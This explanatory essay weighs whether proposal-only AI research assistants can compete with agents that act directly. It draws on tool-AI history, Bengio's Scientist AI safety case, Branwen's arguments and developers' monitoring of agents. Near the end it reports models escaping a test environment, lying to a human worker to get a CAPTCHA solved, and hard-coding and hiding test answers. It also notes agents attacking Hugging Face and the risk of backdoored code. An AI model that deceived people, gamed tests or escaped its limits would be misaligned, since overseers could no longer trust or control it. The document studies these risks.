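# Whether AI research assistants that only propose can keep up with agents that act directly

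## What it means for an AI researcher only to propose

AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems, and developers must decide how much of it the systems may do unaided. A proposal-only assistant suggests experiments, drafts plans and writes code, but leaves every execution step to a person. A direct-acting agent runs the code, launches the experiments and uses the tools itself, over many steps. Some people want AI to take part in AI research only as a proposal-only assistant, so that no idea takes effect unless a person acts on it. Others expect such assistants to lose to direct-acting agents, and developers to drop the restriction once competitors do without it. A middle option is gated execution, in which an agent takes some steps freely and needs a person's approval for others. The dispute covers both capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and alignment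 research, which aims to make them do what their developers and users intend.

### One experiment, run two ways

Research on AI goes round in a loop: someone chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, reads the result and revises the question. Take an invented but ordinary case. A team that trains language models wants to know whether a new learning-rate schedule would save computing time. (The learning rate sets how far each training step shifts the numbers inside the model, and the schedule raises and lowers it over the course of a run.)

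Suppose the team has a proposal-only assistant. A researcher types the question into a chat window. The assistant suggests six small training runs, three with the old schedule and three with the new, in pairs that start from the same random settings, and writes a script for them. She reads the script, notices that it tests the models on the wrong file, corrects it, copies it to the team's computers and starts the runs under her own account. Two of them run out of memory overnight and crash. In the morning she pastes in the error message, reads the suggested fix and restarts the runs. A day later she pastes in the results. The new schedule did better in two of the three pairs, and the assistant suggests longer runs to check whether it is really better. She decides whether they are worth the machine time.

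A direct-acting agent given the same question has an account on the computers and a budget of machine time. It writes the script and launches it, reads the memory error a few minutes after the crash, edits the script and restarts. When the results come in at two to one, it launches the longer runs, since the budget allows them. In the morning, the researcher finds a short report recommending the new schedule, with the script and plots attached. If the agent missed the wrong test file, her best chance of catching it is to read the script closely after she has already seen its conclusion.

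An assistant that only proposes and an agent that acts directly could end with the same script and the same numbers, but a different party would have performed some of the steps in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases that the research group Epoch AI devised: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A proposal-only assistant can contribute to every phase except "run". Because each turn of the research loop passes through that phase, each turn has to wait for a person.

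How much an AI that only proposes has to wait depends on how short the turns are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own practice, describes a test with very short turns. At each model release, Anthropic gives its model, Claude, code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. A model that couldn't run code could still suggest rewrites, but someone would have to run and time each one and type in the result.

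### Conduct and output

An AI researcher's conduct and output can each go right or wrong, and they call for different kinds of trust. Its conduct is what it does while working: the commands it runs, the files it opens or deletes, the machines it connects to, and the messages it sends to other agents. Its output is what it hands over, such as a plan, a script, a table of results, or a recommendation. The assistant in the chat window does hardly anything beyond producing text, while the agent takes actions like these all night.

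Someone might reasonably trust an AI system's output without trusting it to act directly. If the system proposes a script, the researcher can read it, show it to a colleague, try it on a machine with no network connection or throw it away, and it has no effect until she runs it. An agent's actions take effect as it performs them, so if it frees disk space for its runs by deleting a data set that another team needed, the data set is gone even if the agent's report is good.

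Agents also take more actions than any staff could review. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a press account of figures that Anthropic released in September 2026, reports that about 30,000 agents are at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Over August, an automatic monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions before execution and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic's staff can still choose to read the outputs they plan to rely on, but they have to trust other software to review the agents' actions.

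Trusting an assistant's output requires a reader who can judge it. In the example, a careful person can discover within ten minutes that the test file is wrong, but she could miss a subtler flaw. A harmful plan is still harmful when a person carries it out, and an agent can behave impeccably all night and still reach a false conclusion. Withholding execution therefore removes most of the conduct that people would have to trust, but it improves the output only where the person catches mistakes.

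### From oracle AI to tool AI

The idea of a machine that advises but does not act is older than language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided advanced AI systems into oracles, which only answer questions; genies, which carry out requests; and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world.

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was looking into the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. He described a version of the oracle idea to Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters. They later published their phone call and the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky reasoned that if a computer can work out what would follow from each possible action, its designers can have it report the answer and do nothing more. The program he sketched takes a fixed body of data D and a list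 of possible actions. For each action a, a prediction function f estimates the outcome, f(a, D), and a scoring function U rates that outcome by what the user asked for. The program then displays the action with the highest U(f(a, D)). The two men came to call this "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky gave the idea the name that stuck, tool AI, and explained it by contrasting two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the main alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, leaving the driver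 free to change the settings, take another road or ignore it. Programmers can choose to build either a tool or an agent if they can separate the calculation from the action, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. He was less sure that general intelligence would. He was "not highly confident", but found it intuitive, that any intelligence considers and scores its options before executing one.

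Karnofsky also wanted to distinguish tool AI from oracle AI. The oracles he had read about had drives of their own, so people kept them in a box. A tool might misread a question and rank a poor answer first, but without drives it would have no reason to trick anybody. The institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky was not persuaded that this made tool AI a new category, and his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* relabelled the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Karnofsky himself had called it a form of oracle in the previous year's emails.

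Karnofsky's tool has no execution step and no motives, and this combination matters more than the label. A route planner lacks both, so nobody needs to ask which absence makes it safe.

The Google Maps comparison also fits research less well because Karnofsky treated the data as fixed. A tool that needed more would report what it needed and why, and a person could go and get it. But getting more data is a research system's job. The system adds each experiment's result to the data it uses to calculate the next one, so a restriction that doesn't hinder a driver applies again before each experiment. Karnofsky did allow for an early form of gated execution, in which people could stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

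### Three arrangements that share a name

Talk of an AI that "only proposes" can refer to any of three arrangements.

An AI researcher can be limited to proposing in three ways. The first is to build a model that has no goals. The best-known design is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which would be trained to explain and predict without aims of its own. The second is to use an ordinary model without execution rights, meaning permission to carry out actions itself. It may be the same model that powers the company's agents, placed in software that gives it no command line, passwords or network access. The third is a rule that staff run everything. The model may have all the access it needs to act, but the organisation tells staff not to let it.

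| Arrangement | Where the restriction sits | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Model built without goals | In the training | Further training, or a program that acts on the model's answers |
| Ordinary model without execution rights | In the software around the model | A changed setting or a new password |
| House rule that staff run everything | In instructions to staff | An exception from a manager, or one person in a hurry |

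A developer can have any of these without the others. For example, a model can lack goals and still have execution rights. Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that a trivial "master" program could turn a reporting system into an acting one by repeatedly asking it for the best next step and carrying out each answer. His example was a loop that requests the best packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky had said that connecting Google Maps to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting" to a reasonable person, but when Tallinn pressed him, he conceded that the extension was probably simple to make. The same developer could also let ordinary agents run whatever experiments the goal-free model suggested, and then there would be no house rule either.

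Taking away a model's execution rights does not change its goals. Developers train many current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model takes actions and is adjusted according to a reward. Such a model keeps the tendencies it acquired in training when it is limited to a chat window, and it becomes an agent again when someone connects it to a command line. Training only on prediction would not rule out agent-like behavior either. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay hostile to the tool approach, cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that learned only by predicting text and could still play the part of an agent convincingly. Restricting one model also does not set a rule for the whole company, which might withhold execution rights from its most capable system while its staff ran weaker agents all day.

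Finally, a company can rely on a rule alone to limit its AI to proposing. Its models may have goals, and the tools may be available on its servers, but people start each run themselves. This arrangement is the easiest to adopt or abandon.

The separation matters because arguments for one arrangement often do not apply to another. Scientist AI, if anyone can build it, would have no reason to deceive because it would have no goals, but this argument does not apply to an ordinary model with its tools switched off. The house rule has the advantage that a person checks each step before it happens, but only for as long as the person really checks. The term proposal-only assistant specifies only who executes, whatever goals the model has.

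### Where things stood in late 2026

The leading developers no longer work this way. Anthropic recounts that between 2023 and 2025 its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied them into their editors. The chatbots were proposal-only assistants because nothing better was available. Then Claude began to run code itself, and agents at the company now also hand hours of work to other agents. Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own measurement, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At OpenAI, the median researcher works with agents daily. People set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents produce. This is close to the reverse of the proposal-only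 arrangement, since people supply the direction and the agents execute. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Even then, OpenAI did not announce a return to the older practice, but paused some training, hardened the environments in which agents run and extended its monitoring. A developer or a government would therefore have to impose or restore a proposal-only rule.

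### Where the positions part

Whether to limit an AI researcher to proposing depends on four questions. How much does research slow down when a person has to start every run? Do an assistant's ideas stay good if it cannot test them and learns the results only when someone passes them on? How much safer does the restriction make research, given that people can still cause harm by acting on a bad proposal? Can a developer keep the restriction while its rivals let their agents act directly?

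If restricting an AI researcher to proposals slows it only a little, a developer who follows that rule loses little ground to competitors, and a modest gain in safety would justify it. If the loss of speed is large, even a developer convinced of the gain may be unable to keep the rule when others don't. In 2011, Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether groups with rival systems would come under pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for its next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but did not think it very relevant. He expected that whichever group first switched on such a system would gain a decisive lead, so he thought a long contest between several systems was less likely.

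## The case for letting AI propose and people execute

Karnofsky's route planner had no motives and did not carry out its own plans, but it is harder to picture a machine that does research this way. Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where he is scientific director, have made the most developed attempt to describe one. They start by asking what an AI system needs before it can do harm of its own accord.

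### Three ingredients of a dangerous agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the means of acting on the world. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has this because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its designers gave one class twice the weight of another. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, uses the same three pillars.

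Bengio and his co-authors claim that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control of it. They would keep intelligence because it makes the system useful, eliminate goals, and limit affordances to reporting probabilities. By their reasoning either change would be enough, but they propose both because agency comes in degrees and a single safeguard might fail.

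Withholding tools from an ordinary chatbot removes its means of acting but not any unintended goals it has. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces such goals partly to pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text by people with their own goals, some of them bad. Later training rewards the model for answers that people approve of, which gives it a reason to please them. Bengio wants a model that never acquires these tendencies.

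### Research without acting

The proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories, which are causal explanations of the data. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and reports the probability that the answer is right. It averages the predictions of all the plausible theories instead of relying on one, and weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short its description is. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and his co-authors expect this weighting to penalise any theory with a hidden agenda written into it, because the agenda lengthens the description without helping to explain the data.

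The theories also show which experiment to run next. An experiment is worth running if its result will probably shift weight from some theories to others. If T stands for the true theory and R for the result of experiment e, the expected gain in information is

I(T; R | e) = H(T) − E[H(T | R, e)],

where H measures uncertainty in bits and E is the average over possible results. Bengio and colleagues would train a further network to suggest experiments with a high expected gain. It would practise on simulations: draw a candidate experiment, draw a relevant theory, draw the result that would follow if the theory were true, and estimate from many such draws how much the experiment would teach. People then perform or simulate the suggested experiments, the results join the data, and the cycle starts again. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likened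 his idealised scientist to a theorist who tries to understand the data, and left the planning of experiments for later.

The argument is especially strong in alignment research. Researchers who ask an untrusted agent to help design its successors may receive code with back doors they can't detect. Having a person launch that code by hand offers little protection, because she can't see the back doors either. An adviser with no aims would have no motive to plant them.

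In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic objected to the chess example. Anyone could train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and it would become a player as soon as someone labelled its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". Even a language model, in one sense, only predicts the next token. This objection seems right, and it means that the form of a system's output can't show that the system is harmless. But it doesn't settle whether anything in the training favoured certain answers because of what they would cause, which is the question LawZero has since built its case on.

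### The safety case of July 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument formally for one component, the Predictor. This neural network takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign, given the same fixed data and starting assumptions.

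Before training, software would rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. It would record a direct measurement or a proven theorem as a fact. It would record a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website as a claim the society made, and the Predictor would separately estimate whether the claim is true. The network should then learn to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without learning to imitate the writers.

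Training must also never reward a Predictor for what happens once people use its answers, a condition Bengio and his co-authors call consequence invariance. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and subtler selection, such as keeping whichever saved version of the network did best after release. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of an action, including those of its own answers. Later results can be added to the data for the next training run as ordinary observations.

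Separate code screens each answer before release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a harm the designers specified, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of that harm beyond a second limit the designers also set, even with this guardrail in place.

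The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers lie from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

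probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

As an invented example, if no band held more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines because it only averages over the bands, but showing that C and R are small is hard.

For R, Bengio and his co-authors consider only harms that would take many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm might require it to let through 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this figure as a heuristic, and the theorem does not assume independence. But independence is least plausible in the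 case people worry about, a network with a hidden aim, because its errors would share a single cause. They answer that such networks would still be very rare among all those with the same loss, and that training gives no signal pointing towards them.

Nobody can yet check this by counting because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, C and R are not directly computable in practice. A search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not establish it. The low-loss bands matter most because a useful Predictor would be there, but they are also the hardest to sample because a network with random settings almost never answers well.

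The case also requires that the starting assumptions and data be neutral, meaning that nobody selected them to steer the outcome. The ideal reasoner's own answers, released through the guardrail, must be safe together, not only individually. The formal version of consequence invariance is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", and the software that separates facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, deployments in which several Predictors interact, or agents built on top of the Predictor.

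LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), written for a general audience, says that the chance of a dangerous result is extremely small under stated conditions and that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The second claim goes further than the theorem, which only bounds danger. Whether the Predictor would be accurate enough to compete depends on separate premises about language and computing power, which the paper supports with informal arguments. At this stage, the safety case is a good reason to build a small Scientist AI and try to break it, but it would be premature to give one a research programme based on the proof alone.

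### Systems that already work this way

Scientists have meanwhile tried the same division of labour with ordinary language models. In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents running on its Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist types in a research goal, and some agents generate hypotheses while others criticise them, compare them in a tournament and refine the better ones (Gottweis, Weng et al., *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025). The scientist receives a ranked list of hypotheses with proposals for testing them.

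In one trial, the system proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Researchers tested some of them on leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and several inhibited the cells at concentrations doctors could plausibly use. In another trial, the system proposed new targets for treating liver fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. Drugs aimed at some of those targets reduced signs of fibrosis in organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from human cells.

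Another trial tested whether the co-scientist could reach a conclusion that researchers had already reached but not yet published. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out how a family of genetic elements spreads between species of bacteria. Given the question, the co-scientist proposed the same mechanism, in which the elements use tails from different bacteria-infecting viruses to get into new hosts. This was impressive, but *New Scientist* later reported that the system had been working with a 2023 paper in which the same group had already described the elements taking viral tails, so it had less left to work out than it first appeared.

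In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used an AI system from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The system, also called Robin, searched the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris, then suggested a laboratory test and a list of drugs to try. Over more than one round, people ran the tests on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed what to do next. The strongest candidate was ripasudil, a drug already used for another eye disease. A follow-up experiment, also proposed by Robin, suggested that a gene involved in moving fats out of cells may partly explain the drug's effect. Clinical trials would still be needed to show whether ripasudil helps patients with the disease.

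The co-scientist and Robin show that AI can propose biological experiments worth running. They are weaker evidence that an AI that only proposes can keep up with one that acts directly, because neither study included a comparison with an agent that did its own bench work. Robin is also not strictly a proposal-only assistant, since it ran its own code to analyse the results and left people only the physical steps.

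### Why the laboratory suits the division

In most biology laboratories, people handle the cells and instruments even where no rule requires it. The speed of the work also depends mostly on how long the experiment takes. Suppose an assay takes two weeks and a scientist needs one day to read the proposal and set up the assay. Software that did her part instantly would cut each cycle from fifteen days to fourteen, or about 7%. The AI can use the two weeks to read and revise its plans, so it loses little by not running the experiment itself.

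Bengio and colleagues support this approach with the example of protein folding, where an AI system that only predicts structures has transformed the work of people who run experiments. They also suggest that much research could use narrow systems with knowledge of only their own domain, which would reduce the risk further.

In much AI research, by contrast, the experiments are programs run in a data centre, and a small training run may finish in ten minutes. Waiting a day for a person would make such an experiment take more than a hundred times longer. Larger runs take weeks and are more like the biologist's assay. Robin's success is therefore most relevant to these larger runs, which tie up so many machines that somebody would want to review them anyway.

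### If judgement is the scarce input

Supporters also respond to the objection that an AI that only proposes is slow. They argue that the difficulty of knowing what to try is what holds research back, because most experiments teach little and a researcher with good judgement skips them. They conclude that an AI system that supplies this judgement contributes most of the value, and that launching the runs adds comparatively little.

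The formula for information gain shows how large the advantage could be. If there are 1,024 equally likely explanations for why a model fails, only one of them correct, an experiment that rules out half of the remaining explanations yields one bit, so ten such experiments find the answer. An experimenter checking one explanation at a time needs about 512 tests on average. A proposer that could design the ten halving experiments could wait a long time for their results and still finish before the experimenter, provided the tests took equally long and the experimenter could not run many at once.

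Real problems rarely come with a tidy list of possible explanations, or with experiments that each rule out half of them. And an agent that can launch 512 cheap tests overnight doesn't need to choose carefully which to run first. So the claim about judgement is most convincing where experiments are expensive, which is also where waiting for a person matters least.

OpenAI still keeps judgement for people, which is some evidence that it is the scarce input in research at present. This gives only limited support to the case for proposal-only assistants. If companies keep judgement for people because AI systems are not yet good at it, such an assistant has to excel at the part of research that they trust AI with least. Researchers have begun to study this skill by itself, and *rTaste* (2026) evaluates agents on their early-stage research judgement. To keep most of the value, a proposal-only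 assistant would have to do well on such tests without the practice that an agent gets from running its own experiments.

### Too late and too expensive

A sceptic may accept the reasoning behind Scientist AI and still expect it to make no difference, because companies will have automated much of their research with agents before anyone finishes building it. The companies have a long head start, and the full design requires training a new kind of model from scratch, since one that began as an ordinary language model might inherit the human-like drives the design is meant to avoid. LawZero would have to pay for that training without being able to reuse the companies' language models, the most expensive thing they have made.

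Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much work remained. The methods they hoped to use for weighing theories had worked only on specialised problems with short theories, using networks much smaller than the leading models. Systems that separate a model of the world from the machinery for answering questions do very well at games, where the rules are known, but have generally done less well when they must learn the rules themselves, as a Scientist AI would.

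Bengio and his co-authors responded to the worry about timing with a two-track plan. While work on the full system continues, they would adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates the risk of an action and blocks it if the risk is too high, so that something useful is ready whenever the danger arrives. This could help soon, but the guardrail is meant to check agents that other people have built, on the assumption that those agents will execute actions.

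They argue that the full system should need less real-world data than its rivals. The rules of Go fit on a page, and although playing well takes a large network, that network can practise on games generated from the rules. A system that had found short, accurate theories of the world could generate its own practice material in the same way. All of Wikipedia is much smaller than the data that companies use to train language models. If the analogy holds, a developer that started late could make up for having less data, but it would still need the computing power. Nobody has demonstrated the data saving at the scale of a leading model.

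LawZero's 2026 work also addresses capability, arguing that the Predictor could do more than advise. The safety case places any agency that a larger system requires in "scaffolding", ordinary code that calls the Predictor, uses tools and takes actions. The Predictor also serves as the guardrail on each step. LawZero describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". A company could then have an honest system that also gets things done, with forecasts from a component that has no stake in the outcome.

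This reply gives up the proposal-only restriction. The Predictor still has no goals, but the system around it has execution rights. This is a form of gated execution in which software, rather than a person, decides which steps may go ahead. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors had listed nearly the same construction, a loop like Tallinn's "master" program, among the ways their system could go wrong. The planned version differs in that it has a guardrail and its code is open to inspection.

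Those differences could matter a great deal, but the theorem does not extend to them. It covers a Predictor that either answers or stays silent, with silence as the cautious choice. An agent halfway through a task may have no such option, because stopping can also do harm. Bengio and colleagues note that it would need some other safe fallback, and they leave safety cases for agents built on the Predictor to future work.

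A developer who accepts the reply would therefore replace the person who runs each experiment with a better-behaved gatekeeper, and would lose the proof that made the Predictor attractive. One who wants people to keep running the experiments can still use the Predictor as an adviser, but must show the sceptic that good proposals make up for the waiting. The best evidence for this so far comes from laboratories where everyone has to wait.

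## The case that agents will outperform assistants that only propose

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes two arguments against Karnofsky's tool AI. His economic argument is that a person who has to approve and carry out each step holds up everything else, and that users will prefer a system that works without her. He also claims that a system that chooses its own actions will learn more and reason better, so a tool would fall behind even at giving advice. If only the economic argument is right, a developer with a proposal-only rule loses time, but if both are right, its assistant's ideas get worse as well.

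### The person as the slowest step

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, improving the software can never more than double the firm's speed. As the software gets faster, the overseer accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing her. Branwen thinks this gain may eventually justify replacing her with a program that is much faster but worse in many respects.

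He also mentions a failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty software placed many unintended orders in 2012 and lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. Branwen does not find this very surprising, because a firm with enough people in the loop to catch such an error would be too slow to make money. Fast trading is an extreme case, though, because a trader who acts a moment late may get nothing. A research team can still use what it learns a day late.

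His other example is advanced chess, in which human players consult chess programs during a game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters let the programs do most of the playing, and won by choosing well among several programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

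AI research had not reached that last stage by 2026. OpenAI reports that over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. That looks more like the middle period of advanced chess, when a person with good judgement still added a lot. But a misclick is an error in carrying out a move, not in choosing one, and a proposal-only rule reserves the carrying out for people. The chess example therefore supports keeping people as judges more than it supports keeping them as operators.

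Branwen adds that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach her destination. He cites YouTube, which moved from a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch to one trained by reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and attributed the gain to the new system taking into account the later effects of its recommendations.

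YouTube's viewers still chose what to click, so the new system had no more power to act than the old one. It improved because its training took account of what people did with its suggestions, which LawZero's consequence invariance condition forbids. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to train an adviser like an agent even if it never lets the adviser act.

Branwen expects people to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse. But he allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters or fear of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents.

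### Choosing what to learn from

In his argument about intelligence, Branwen uses "action" broadly. A neural network acts when it concentrates on one part of its input or computes for longer on a hard question. A training program acts when it picks the next examples or changes the learning rate. Designing a new network and running an experiment in the outside world are also actions. In each case, a system that can choose puts its effort where it will learn most.

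A program learns very little from most data. If it has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it needs more photographs of cats, and another dog would barely help. Some useful data do not exist until someone tries to produce them. Branwen imagines a robot arm learning to grip from a record of random movements. The record would probably contain no successful grips, so the program has to try its best guess, see how it fails and try a better one.

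He also points to AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human players' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Self-play took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly by exposing it to positions that never came up in the human games. Yet AlphaGo did not need execution rights to use what it had learned. When it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a person placed the stones for it.

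A proposal-only assistant can also do much of what Branwen counts as action. It can concentrate on the relevant part of a question and reason about it for an hour, and its developer can let it practise in simulations beforehand. The intelligence argument applies to it only to the extent that depending on people for new experimental results puts it at a disadvantage.

Branwen wrote most of the essay before large language models existed, and their success poses a difficulty for its argument, because they acquired much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text they did not choose. In a later addition, he replies that imitation is itself a form of reinforcement learning, carried out on a record of what others did. If he is right, a system can learn a good deal from other people's actions without taking any of its own, which narrows the gap between tools and agents.

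### A fixed plan and an adaptive one

The search for good training settings shows how much a team can gain by letting early results guide later experiments. Suppose the team from the earlier example has 64 learning-rate schedules to compare and 384 hours of machine time. Under a fixed plan, it trains a model with each schedule for six hours and keeps the best.

*Successive halving* is an adaptive plan that divides the same hours differently. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes it as giving every setting a small equal budget, dropping the worse half, doubling the budget for the rest, and repeating until one is left.

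| Round | Schedules still running | Further hours for each | Machine-hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 64 |

If each run resumes where it stopped, the last two schedules will have had 63 hours of training each when the team compares them, compared with six under the fixed plan. The team can then see differences that appear only late in training. But if the best schedule starts slowly, the team may drop it after the first hour. Starting with fewer schedules would give each more time, but might leave out the best one.

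*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) gives a formula for the saving. For n settings whose final results are evenly spaced, and leaving out a factor common to both methods, a budget of about

4n log₂(n)

is enough for successive halving to find the best one, while a fixed plan that gives every setting an equal share can need

n².

With 16 settings, successive halving and the fixed plan need the same budget. With 64, successive halving needs 1,536 and the fixed plan needs 4,096, and with 1,024 the fixed plan needs about 26 times as much. *Hyperband* (2016) likewise finds that when the settings are drawn at random, successive halving may need a substantially smaller budget than dividing it equally among the settings.

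This advantage is large, but it doesn't require an AI agent. The rule for dropping schedules is simple enough to write down beforehand, so a proposal-only assistant could put it in a script. A person would start the script once, and ordinary software would then drop every schedule that met the rule without further approval.

An agent has an advantage when a result calls for a step that isn't in the script. Suppose the eight schedules left after the third round all have the highest learning rates on the list. The best rate is probably higher than any listed, and an agent could add higher rates and continue. The script would finish searching the wrong range, and the assistant would find out only when somebody showed it the results. The strength of the intelligence argument therefore depends on how often research produces such surprises. We can't tell that from Branwen's examples, since most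 of them are problems with a clear score and a known set of options.

### An agent can always just answer

Branwen also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can do, because it can choose to answer the question and take no other action. Where acting would not help, it does this and equals the tool. Where acting would help, it can do better. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V(x) is the value of doing x, then

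max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best option in each set. A real agent takes the option it estimates to be best, and each extra option is another it could misjudge. Branwen acknowledges part of this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and that it can look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the case depends on these assumptions. Suppose that in 90 of 100 research tasks, an agent that acts saves a researcher two hours compared with one that only reports, and that in the other ten, acting does damage that takes 30 hours to repair. An agent that recognises all ten, and only reports on those, saves 180 hours. An agent that recognises none of them saves the same 180 hours but causes 300 hours of repairs. The agent must recognise at least four of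 the ten to break even.

That still assumes that supervision takes no time. If checking the agent's work takes an extra hour per task, the agent must recognise eight of the ten to be worth using. The comparison also assumes that both systems use the same model. A developer who trusted its strongest model to give advice but not to act would be comparing that model with a weaker agent.

In practice, agents' errors and the supervision they need have both taken time and resources. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. The company still uses agents, so its managers presumably think agents help the company more than they harm it. Their decision is weaker evidence about harm to other people.

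The superset argument therefore shows that a good enough agent would match any tool. It becomes more relevant as agents get better at recognising when to stop, but it cannot show that a particular agent is good enough.

### Whether a developer can choose to build a tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that developers can keep producing tools even if they want to. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they get whatever the training favours. The book's online supplement, *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. Longer tasks also demand more initiative.

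The supplement gives several examples. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, thought up a way to have a human worker solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, and users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other files.

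The models in the first two cases had some means of acting, so these cases do not show that a model confined to a chat window would escape. The Claude case is a bigger problem for a proposal-only assistant, because code with hard-coded answers is just as misleading when a person runs it.

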